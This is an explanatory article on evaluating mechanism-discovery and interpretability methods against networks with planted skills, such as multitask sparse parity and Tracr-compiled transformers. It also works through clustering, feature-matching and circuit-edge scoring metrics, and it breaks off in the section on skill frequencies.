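# Testing Mechanism Discovery on Networks with Known, Planted Skills

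## What is a planted-skill testbed, and why does mechanism discovery need one?

A planted-skill testbed is a dataset or a small neural network whose designer chose in advance which skills the network needs. A skill is a subtask or an algorithm, such as sorting a list of numbers. Researchers build these testbeds to check tools from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Some of those tools take a trained network and return a list of its mechanisms, which are the parts of the computation that each carry out one skill. Nobody can check such a list for a large language model, because the correct list is unknown, but a testbed's designer knows the correct list, which researchers call the ground truth.

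### What is inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures its errors with a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To decide how to adjust them, the program computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each example has its own gradient, so one can compare two examples by checking whether their gradients are large for the same weights. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes, and they differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

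The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is about the simplest useful network. It multiplies the input by one matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are its neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use MLPs as building blocks. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard picture, in which every layer reads the stream and adds something to it:

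h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how much every token should draw on the tokens before it, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the vector at that token's position. The MLP layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each component adds its output to these vectors, researchers can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that carries out a given behaviour.

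To test whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they overwrite its activation and see what happens to the output. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the part's value on another input (called resampling or interchange). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a model into states it would never reach on its own. The choice of replacement can change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of small groups of neurons in pretrained language models, reports that zeroing and resampling gave entirely different results for the same neurons.

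Superposition is another reason we can't simply read mechanisms off the neurons. It occurs when a network represents more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it represented more than two, as directions that overlapped a little, and the ReLU filtered out much of the resulting interference. In such a network, one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Neurons like this are common in language models, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis, since other causes can also produce them.

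### Naming the behaviour first, or not

Most circuit research starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. In the usual workflow, as Conmy and colleagues describe it, researchers write prompts that elicit the behaviour, choose a metric for it, and decide how finely to divide the model (into heads and MLP layers, say, or single neurons). They then ablate connections one at a time and discard those that barely affect the metric. One behaviour Conmy and colleagues study is how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the ablation step. For this behaviour it kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

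The researcher behind such a result has chosen the behaviour and the prompts, and has assumed, usually without checking, that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the standard workflow averages each edge's importance over the whole dataset and returns one circuit. If the model used two mechanisms, no step in this workflow could separate them.

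Unsupervised discovery starts without a named behaviour or labelled examples of one. From the network and a general sample of data, it must determine how many mechanisms there are and which examples use each, both of which a supervised researcher assumes at the start.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at mechanism discovery on a language model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They conjecture that what a network learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. Their method for finding quanta, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), groups examples whose gradients point in similar directions. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients on that module's weights should be similar, while irrelevant modules should contribute roughly nothing. They applied QDG to 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in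 the Pythia suite, a family of open language models, had predicted correctly and with confidence. They set the number of clusters to 400 and judged that "many, though not all" showed some coherent behaviour. One cluster contained examples of continuing a numerical sequence. The correct next token differed from example to example, so the grouping could not have come from the answer alone.

Other unsupervised methods divide up the network instead of grouping examples. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute this method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. A sparse autoencoder does something comparable to activations. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from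 a large dictionary. The researcher picks the dictionary's size, much as Michaud and colleagues picked 400 clusters.

### Why a pretrained model cannot grade the answer

Suppose that a method returns 400 clusters from a language model and all of them look sensible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader can see that a cluster's examples resemble one another as text, but not whether the network processes them with the same parts. Two clusters that look distinct may share one mechanism, a tidy cluster may contain two, and the reader can't tell from the output which skills the method missed. Michaud and colleagues say that it is unclear in advance how many clusters to ask for, and they plotted cluster sizes for many choices. Their method also puts every token in exactly one cluster, which amounts to assuming that each prediction depends on a single skill. They call such predictions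 monogenic, and those that depend on several skills polygenic, and they describe the assumption as probably unrealistic. Consistent with this, they found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, whereas a single skill should have produced one sharp drop. If most tokens are polygenic, the correct answer isn't a partition of the examples, so no choice of cluster number will produce it.

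A numerical score seems a safer judge than a reader's impression, and for circuits the usual one is faithfulness: how much of the model's behaviour remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues use a common form of it,

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer over a wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with the whole circuit ablated too. If the full model favours the correct answer by 4 units, the ablated model by 0 and the circuit by 3.2, faithfulness is 0.8, which is about the level that researchers usually ask for. A high value shows that the circuit contains enough to do the job. It does not show that the circuit is a single mechanism: Rai and colleagues found that one circuit built from a mixture of two tasks can score about as well on each as a circuit built for that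 task alone.

It doesn't show that the circuit is the only candidate either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single one could have several incompatible interpretations of which logic gate each neuron implements. The experiment establishes that a wrong explanation can get a perfect score, but it doesn't measure how common this is in practice, since the network is far smaller than a language model.

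The score can also misrank candidate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods had produced on four tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. Agreement on new prompts may not show that a circuit has the right mechanism, and this is hard to check in a pretrained model, so they repeated the comparison on small transformers with built-in circuits. In one of these, under zero ablation, a deliberately damaged circuit scored higher than the built-in one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the damaged circuits that scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling ablation, the rate on the same network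 was 1.1%. Comparing against the built-in circuit made it possible to tell which kind of ablation gave the better ranking.

Parameter decomposition has a similar problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into components and checks whether the components that matter on an input can replace the whole model. The loss was between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the test sampled the components to keep, compared with 2.71 for the original model. A correct decomposition should pass this check, and failing badly would be strong evidence that a decomposition is wrong. But a decomposition that splits one mechanism into three, or merges two that usually occur together, might also pass.

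Researchers have sometimes treated circuits that people found by hand as the ground truth. Conmy and colleagues scored their algorithms this way and described the metric as imperfect. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, call human-curated circuits expensive and possibly unreliable. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed position, which accepts any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it, rather than seeking the one true explanation. That may be good enough for a single circuit. It helps less with a method that produces an inventory of mechanisms, because checking whether the inventory is complete requires knowing which mechanisms the model contains.

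### Three places to put the ground truth

The designer can plant skills in the data. In multitask sparse parity, for example, some of the input bits mark which of many small parity problems the network has to solve on that input. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use synthetic inputs whose features the designer generates individually, setting how often each is active and how much it counts towards the loss. The designer therefore knows how many skills the data contains, how frequent each one is, and which of them an example calls for, but not what the network has learned. In the five-feature experiment, the network trained on frequently active features represented only two of the five, so a discovery method that reported two would have been right about the network but wrong by the designer's list. A network may also use shared components for two planted skills, or several redundant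 components for one.

Planting a skill directly in the weights removes that doubt, because no training takes place. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer and reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each of the program's variables. The designer therefore knows which head or MLP layer performs which step. It remains unproved that trained networks look anything like this, and Lindner and colleagues claim only that training could in principle arrive at such weights. Gupta and colleagues object that most weights and activations in these models are zero and that no features are in superposition. A discovery method might do well on them simply because nearly everything nonzero is part of the planted mechanism.

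A compromise is to train the network but force it towards a known algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this technique, called interchange intervention training. For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c, with the subtotal assigned to a chosen part of the network. The network is run on 1, 2, 3, but that part's activation is replaced with the one it has on 4, 5, 6. If the part carries the subtotal, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, and training penalises any other answer. Parts with no assigned role can still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues largely prevented this by also swapping activations in those parts and penalising any change in the result. They trained their networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on held-out data.

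That guarantee covers only the task's inputs and the swaps that the tests perform. On other inputs the supposedly idle parts may start to matter, and even on the task they can contribute a constant amount that swapping never reveals. The weights resemble those of an ordinary trained network much more closely than Tracr's do, though a network trained to follow a human-written algorithm may still be organised differently from one that learned its own.

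The three approaches also differ in how much of the unsupervised problem they cover. Each network in Gupta and colleagues' collection performs a single task, and they note that this leaves too few features for superposition to appear. Such networks can be used to test whether a method finds the steps of one algorithm, but not whether it would count the skills correctly in a network with hundreds. To test that, researchers mostly rely on data with planted skills, the approach whose answer key is least certain to describe the network.

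For any discovery method, we can then ask whether it recovers what the designer planted and, if it does, whether that predicts anything about its performance on a language model whose skills nobody chose. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their own toy networks to real ones.

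## How does multitask sparse parity plant skills, and what do networks learn from it?

In multitask sparse parity, the planted skills are many small parity problems. Much of a network's behavior on the full dataset follows from how it learns a single problem.

### One parity problem

In the sparse parity problem, the input is a random string of n bits. The label is the parity of the bits at k fixed positions, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from labeled strings which positions matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

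Finding the relevant bits is hard because a nearly correct set predicts the label no better than chance. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 2, 6 and 9, and a learner computes the parity of bits 2, 6 and 11. Bits 9 and 11 are independent coin flips, so the learner is right half the time and cannot tell from its accuracy that two of its three positions are correct.

Ordinary training solves the problem anyway, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They tried strings of up to 30 bits, with k from 2 to 4, on MLPs, transformers and some less common architectures. In every combination except a few fragile ones with small batches, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy with a suitable learning rate. On almost all the architectures, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell steeply.

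Barak and colleagues argue that the network makes gradual progress while the loss is flat, rather than searching at random for the right positions. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of their million runs did. They trace the progress to the gradient. For a ReLU neuron whose weights all start out equal, the gradient is slightly larger on the bits that determine the label than on the others. The difference is too small to show up in the loss, but training gradually amplifies it until the network has the right positions. A flat loss therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a mechanism, since part of it may already be present in the weights. Their proof for MLPs needs a special starting point and very large batches, and for other settings they rely on measurements.

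### Many parity problems in one dataset

Michaud and colleagues combined many such problems. For each subtask, the designer draws a random subset of k of the n task bits. Each input starts with one control bit per subtask, exactly one of which is 1, followed by the task bits. If control bit i is 1, the label is the parity of the task bits in subset i.

Take 3 control bits, 6 task bits, and the subsets {1,4}, {2,6} and {3,5}. If the control bits are 010, the second subset applies. With task bits 101101, bit 2 is 0 and bit 6 is 1, so the label is 1. The same task bits can have a different label under another control bit:

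| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 and 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 3 and 5 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The task bits are uniformly random, but the subtasks are not equally common. Subtask i appears with probability

p_i = i^−(α+1) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and α sets how quickly the frequencies fall off. In the main experiment there were 500 subtasks, with n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.4. At these settings the most common subtask supplies about 35% of the examples and the 500th supplies about one in 17,000. A batch of 20,000 examples, the size that Michaud and colleagues used, contains on average about one example of the rarest subtask.

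With 500 random subsets of three positions in 100 bits, each bit belongs to 15 subsets on average, so a neuron that reads one bit could serve several subtasks. If the draws are independent, there is also about an even chance that at least two subtasks have the same subset. The network would then need at most 499 different parities for the 500 subtasks on the designer's list.

A known list of subtasks can still be useful when it only limits how many meaningful features there can be. For this reason, the sparse autoencoder experiments described in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) use a much smaller version of the task, with 3 subtasks of 4 bits each.

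### What networks learn, and in what order

Michaud and colleagues trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, as it does on a single parity problem. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the mean loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

The mean loss falls smoothly because each drop is small when averaged over the whole dataset. A network that hasn't learned a subtask can only guess on its examples, and guessing has a loss of about 1 bit per example, so the mean loss in bits is roughly the combined frequency of the unlearned subtasks. Learning the ten most common subtasks would lower it from 1 bit to about 0.27, and learning the hundred most common would lower it to about 0.06. Learning the hundredth subtask lowers the mean by only about 0.0005 bits, even though the loss on that subtask's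 examples falls from 1 bit to almost zero.

The same pattern appeared when they varied the width of the network or the number of training examples. The network learned each subtask once the width or number of examples passed a rough threshold. They offer this as a possible explanation of scaling laws, the finding that the mean loss of language models falls as a power of model size and of data. If a network has learned the n most frequent subtasks out of a very long list, the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to n^−α, which is also a power law.

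The results for width were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. A narrow network therefore may not have exactly the most frequent skills on the designer's list, so one has to test each subtask separately, which the control bits make easy. In their analysis of training time, Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its mean test loss was below 0.1 bits.

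Their theory also predicts the speed of learning, but less accurately. If learning a subtask takes a fixed number of its own examples, the time needed should be proportional to 1/p, where p is the subtask's frequency. They measured p^−0.81, so a subtask 100 times rarer than another took about 42 times as long to learn. The theory also implies that the loss should fall with the number of training steps S as S^−0.29, but they measured S^−0.45.

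Faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of that gap. Putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to about 0.35. Some of the rest probably comes from the finite number of subtasks. The derivation assumes an endless supply of ever rarer subtasks, but here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500, which bends the curve downwards.

The training algorithm also matters. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) varied Adam's settings on the same task, and no setting gave exactly the predicted exponents. The best-performing settings tended to give exponents between the prediction of Michaud and colleagues and that of a "domino" model. The domino prediction is steeper and follows if the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training steps.

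These departures concern the pace of learning, so they don't change the list of planted skills. The theory's assumption that every skill takes up the same amount of network matters more for counting mechanisms. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that on synthetic tasks ranked by frequency, when frequencies fell off steeply, wider networks used some of their extra width to add directions for the most common tasks instead of learning rarer ones. A discovery method that finds more components in a wider network may therefore be correct even if that network has no more skills than a narrower one.

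### A solvable model of how skills emerge

Michaud and colleagues show experimentally that skills appear one by one, but they don't derive this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues attempt to do so in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), where they write each skill as a function g_k of the input. If control bit k is off, g_k is 0. If it is on, g_k is +1 when the relevant parity is even and −1 when it is odd. In the example above, with control bits 010 and task bits 101101, g_2 is −1, and g_1 and g_3 are both 0.

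Only one of these functions is nonzero on each input, so the product of two different ones is always 0. This makes the functions orthogonal, or uncorrelated with each other. When control bit k is on, the network's target is S·g_k, where the constant S sets the size of the output.

Nam and colleagues then define the skill strength R_k as the average of g_k times the network's output, over all inputs with control bit k on. If the network always gives the right answer at full size, R_k = S. If it always gives the right sign but at half the size, R_k = S/2. If its output doesn't depend on the task bits, R_k = 0, because the parity is even on half the inputs and odd on the other half. R_k measures how far the network has learned each skill without a cutoff such as 0.1 bits.

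Their model of the network is a sum over skills:

f = a_1·b_1·g_1 + a_2·b_2·g_2 + …

The skill functions are already built in. Training adjusts only the numbers a_k and b_k, and the strength of a skill is their product. The two numbers play the role of two layers of weights. The gradient on a_k is proportional to b_k and the other way round, so when both are tiny, neither grows much, and as one grows it speeds up the other. If they start out equal, the strength follows

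dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(S − R_k)

where η is the learning rate. Growth is slow while R_k is near 0, fastest halfway, and slow again as R_k approaches S, which gives the plateau and the sudden rise. The frequency p_k only multiplies the speed. From equal starting strengths, every skill therefore follows the same curve, stretched in time by a factor of 1/p_k. If the strengths start out small enough, the model finishes learning one skill before it begins the next.

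A real network has no built-in skill functions and must find the relevant bits itself. Nam and colleagues account for this by fitting one constant for each resource (time, data and width) to a network trained on a single skill. With the fitted constants, learning is 22 times slower, and a skill requires 800 training examples and 4 hidden neurons. The model then roughly predicted when each of five skills would emerge in a two-layer MLP with n = 32 and k = 3. They also trained a transformer on five skills, and the times at which the skills emerged followed the predicted power of k.

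The model predicts when a skill starts to appear more accurately than when the network has fully learned it. Nam and colleagues explain that the MLP needs several neurons for one parity and that these learn at different speeds, so the last part of learning takes longer than in the model. Results for width also varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their few neurons on rarer skills and neglected common ones. The main test had only five skills, and most experiments used 1,000 hidden neurons, so there was little need for skills to compete for them. The model's 1/p timing also conflicts with the p^−0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured with 500 subtasks. Nam and colleagues trained mostly without Adam, which may explain some of the difference.

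The skills are orthogonal as functions, but we can't infer from this where in the network they are, because a network can compute two uncorrelated functions with the same neurons.

### Skills that build on other skills

The planted skills described so far are independent, so learning one doesn't require learning any other. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduced compositional multitask sparse parity to remove that limitation. In this version the subsets don't overlap, several control bits can be on at once, and the label is the parity of all the task bits in the selected subsets. In the earlier example, control bits 110 select task bits 1, 4, 2 and 6, with values 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 1. The parity of the two subsets' separate answers, 0 and 1, gives the same label. Inputs with one control bit on are called atomic, and the others are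 composite.

In the main experiment by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, each of four atomic tasks used its own 4 of the 64 task bits, and a composite task used all 16 of those bits. A network that learns the composite task directly has to find the right 16 bits among about 5 × 10^14 possible sets. An atomic task is far easier because there are only about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64. When networks trained on an equal mixture of the five tasks, they learned the atomic tasks first, and 27 of 40 went on to learn the composite task within 2 billion samples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it in that many samples, even though they saw more examples of it than the successful networks did.

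Every batch contained all the tasks, and the networks learned the atomic ones first because they were easier. Earlier theory covers the case where the trainer controls the order. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that in some settings a two-layer network can learn large parities if it sees sparse inputs before dense ones. Fully connected networks trained on the same inputs in mixed order need more steps.

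One explanation for the composite result is that the network computes the four atomic parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in the second, which reduces the 16-bit problem to a 4-bit one. The effect of depth is consistent with this. Networks with one hidden layer of the same width learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, and more slowly. When that layer was widened until the parameter counts matched, they learned it in 16 of 40. But the explanation can't be complete, because the atomic tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, which have no later layer to combine the answers in.

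Another reason the designer can't be sure the network contains the hierarchy is that the parity of several parities is just the parity of all the bits together, so the task doesn't require a network to compute the atomic answers on the way. The hierarchical sparse parity task in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) avoids this by combining local parities with NAND, which gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The grouping matters with NAND: for the inputs 1, 1, 0, combining the first two first gives 1, while combining the last two first gives 0. The order of composition is therefore part of the task, although the task still doesn't determine how the network carries out the computation.

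### Do the skills sit in separate neurons?

If each planted skill occupied its own neurons, deleting the neurons that a chosen skill doesn't need would also remove the other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this on networks with two hidden layers, trained on two unrelated families of skills. Each family had three atomic tasks of 3 bits and the composite of all three. They chose the composite task of one family, measured how much ablating each neuron changed the loss on that task, and then removed neurons, starting with the least important.

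Accuracy on the chosen task usually fell quickly during pruning. Another 1,000 steps of training on that task alone often restored it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But the most heavily pruned networks that could still recover the chosen task could often also recover some performance on the unrelated composite task. Some neurons mattered for tasks in both families.

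The amount of overlap depended on the random seed. With the same planted skills, pruning for one composite task permanently removed the other in some networks but not in others. The planted skills therefore don't determine which neurons a network uses, so a discovery method may be correct when it finds shared neurons in one network and separate neurons in another.

They could also make the skills separable. They trained the network further on the chosen composite task with group lasso, which penalizes the total size of each neuron's weights and so pushes whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more aggressively, and they couldn't recover the unrelated composite task at any level of pruning. But the extra training changes the network, so it doesn't reveal separate mechanisms that were there all along. It also left out the unrelated tasks.

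This evidence is only about neurons. The skills might still occupy separate directions, each spread across many neurons, and removing neurons in order of importance is a crude way to look for them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better. They saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model from Meta. When they pruned it for Python code and then retrained it, removing random components worked about as well as removing those scored least important for Python. Retraining may have hidden some of the difference, since pruning by score worked better at the start.

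### What language has that this task lacks

In multitask sparse parity, the control bits indicate which skill an input needs. Text has no such marker, so a language model has to infer from the context which skill a prediction needs. The control bits also give a discovery method an easy cue, because all examples of a subtask have the same control bit on. A method that groups examples correctly, for instance by clustering their gradients, may succeed partly because of this cue.

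Each example in the original task is monogenic, so a network that has learned some of the subtasks has a loss close to zero on those and close to 1 bit on the rest. Michaud and colleagues looked for such a split in the Pythia language models and didn't find it. Losses near zero were the most common, but the other losses didn't cluster around a second value, and most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

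Skills in language also depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the view that skills are independent for leaving these dependencies largely unexplored, and notes that language models learn short word sequences before longer ones. The compositional task does include such dependencies, but its designers call it "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether curriculum effects are as strong in real tasks. Developers can often train a good specialised model on data from its domain alone.

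The planted skills are also unusually alike. In the main experiments every subtask is a parity of the same number of bits, so subtasks differ in frequency but hardly at all in difficulty. Finding two of the three relevant bits doesn't improve a network's predictions, so each skill looks like a single indivisible unit. By contrast, knowing part of a grammatical rule or a fact usually improves a prediction a little. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, and the parity task is built to have that property.

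## How is recovery of planted skills scored?

A designer who knows the planted skills can check a discovery method on how many skills it found, which examples use each skill, which weights or components carry each skill, and how often each skill comes up. These need separate scores because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Grouping the examples

Suppose twelve examples each use one planted skill. Six use skill A, four use B and two use C. A method sorts them into three groups, splitting A into two groups of three and merging B and C into one group of six.

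The simplest score is purity. We label each group with its most common skill and compute the share of examples that match their group's label:

purity = (1/N) × (sum over groups of the number of examples with the group's most common skill)

Here the score is (3 + 3 + 4)/12 = 0.83. The two examples of C are in a group labelled B, so the rare skill has no group of its own. The number of groups is still correct, so a correct count doesn't show that a method found the right skills.

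Purity is also easy to inflate, because it equals 1 if every example gets its own group (Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook section). Rai and colleagues similarly check whether each of their clusters contains examples of a single known task, and a method could pass this check by splitting tasks into needlessly small clusters.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of examples instead. Twelve examples make P = 66 pairs. The method puts M = 3 + 3 + 15 = 21 pairs together, and the true skills put S = 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 pairs together. The two agree on T = 3 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 13 of these. If we shuffled the examples at random while keeping all the group sizes, the expected agreement would be E = M × S / P = 7. The score is

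ARI = (T − E) / ((M + S)/2 − E)

which is (13 − 7)/(21.5 − 7) = 0.41. The older Rand index, without the correction for chance, is the share of all 66 pairs that the two groupings treat alike, and here it is 0.74. It also counts pairs that both groupings keep apart. Most pairs are of this kind when there are many groups, so according to Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, it comes out close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering.

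### Splitting, merging and rare skills

To see how the scores treat each mistake, we can separate the two. The table adds two further scores. One-to-one accuracy pairs each group with at most one skill and counts the examples that match. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much an example's group tells us about its skill, corrected for chance in the same way as the ARI:

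AMI = (I − E[I]) / ((H(groups) + H(skills))/2 − E[I])

where I is the mutual information between groups and skills, H is entropy, and E[I] is the expected value of I after random shuffling.

| What the method does | Purity | ARI | AMI | One-to-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits A, gets B and C right | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Merges B and C, gets A right | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
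| Does both | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gives every example its own group | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Purity doesn't fall when the method splits A. The ARI falls more for the split than for the merge, even though only the merge loses a skill, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a skill's size. Splitting A separates 9 pairs that belong together, while merging B and C joins 8 that don't. For someone who wants a complete inventory of mechanisms, the merge is probably the worse mistake, since two groups that carry the same skill can still be compared and joined later.

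This matters a lot for multitask sparse parity, where a few subtasks supply most of the examples. With 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, about 80% of the pairs of examples that share a subtask come from the most common one. Suppose a method puts each of the ten most common subtasks in its own group and the other 490 in a single group. On test examples drawn at the planted frequencies, its ARI is about 0.77. If the test set contains equally many examples of every subtask, the same grouping scores below 0.001. An ARI on this task is hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers sampled the examples.

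*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unbalanced and some are small. By that rule, AMI is better suited to skills with power-law frequencies.

We can't tell from either number how many skills the method got wrong, which is why Fränti prefers the centroid index. In the version that works for any kind of grouping, we link each group to the skill with which it shares the most examples and count the skills that receive no link. We then do the same from skills to groups. For the method that makes both mistakes, the count is 1 in each direction, because skill C has no group and one of A's groups is surplus. In one test that Fränti describes, an algorithm misplaced 18 of 100 planted clusters and still scored 0.96 on normalised mutual information, which is similar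 to AMI but without the correction for chance. However, the centroid index doesn't change when individual examples are in the wrong group, as long as the groups still match the skills.

### Examples that use several skills

All these scores assume that each example belongs to one group. When an example can use several skills, we can treat each component that a method finds as a detector for one skill, and compute

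precision = (examples where the component is active and the skill applies) / (examples where the component is active)

recall = (examples where the component is active and the skill applies) / (examples where the skill applies)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations generated from 16,384 planted feature directions in 768 dimensions. It matches each SAE unit to the planted feature whose direction is closest, then checks whether the two are active on the same inputs.

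Several units can match the same feature and all have decent F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of units. If 100 units match 60 different features, uniqueness is 0.6.

### Matching directions and components

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of agreement for directions in activation space or columns of a weight matrix. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. There are two ways to combine the similarities into a score.

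Bushnaq and colleagues score their weight components by mean max cosine similarity. For each planted direction, they take the highest cosine similarity with any component, then average over the planted directions. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so they also report the average ratio of the matched component's length to the planted column's length. This ratio is below 1 if the method recovers the right direction but shrinks it.

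Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use one-to-one matching, again with the Hungarian algorithm:

MCC = (sum of the absolute cosine similarities of the matched pairs) / min(L, N)

where L is the number of units, N the number of planted features, and MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient.

Mean max cosine similarity and MCC differ when a method merges two planted directions. Suppose two planted directions are 60 degrees apart, and the method returns one component halfway between them and another perpendicular to that component. The halfway component has a similarity of 0.87 with both planted directions, so the mean max cosine similarity is 0.87. MCC matches components one-to-one, so it can use the halfway component only once. The other planted direction pairs with the perpendicular component, at 0.5, so the MCC is 0.68.

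One-to-one matching doesn't always catch omissions, however, because the formula divides by the smaller of the two counts. An SAE with 4,096 units could score a perfect 1 on the benchmark while leaving 12,288 of the planted features without a unit. This is partly deliberate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this width because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer units than the unknown number of true features. The score therefore measures how cleanly the SAE captured some features, but can't show that it found them all.

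Reconstruction scores can't replace any of these. On the same benchmark, one type of SAE reconstructed the activations best but matched the planted directions poorly.

### Circuit edges

When the designer knows the true edges of a circuit, precision is the share of a method's selected edges that are in the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true edges that the method selected. Most methods give each edge an importance score and keep those above a cutoff, so both measures depend on the cutoff.

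Gupta and colleagues run each method over a range of settings instead of choosing one threshold. They plot recall against the false positive rate, the share of wrong edges that the method keeps. The area under this curve, called the ROC curve, summarises it in one number (AUC). For a method that ranks the edges, the AUC is the probability that a random true edge ranks above a random wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

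A method can have a high AUC but poor precision when the true circuit is small. Suppose a network has 32,000 edges, of which 70 belong to the circuit, and a method keeps all 70 along with 1% of the others. Recall is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.01, an excellent point on the ROC curve. But the method also kept about 319 wrong edges, so its precision is only 0.18. The problem is less severe in the networks of Gupta and colleagues, which are much smaller.

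### Frequencies

Because subtask frequencies in multitask sparse parity follow a power law, a plot of log size against log rank gives a straight line,

log(size of the r-th largest group) ≈ c − s × log r

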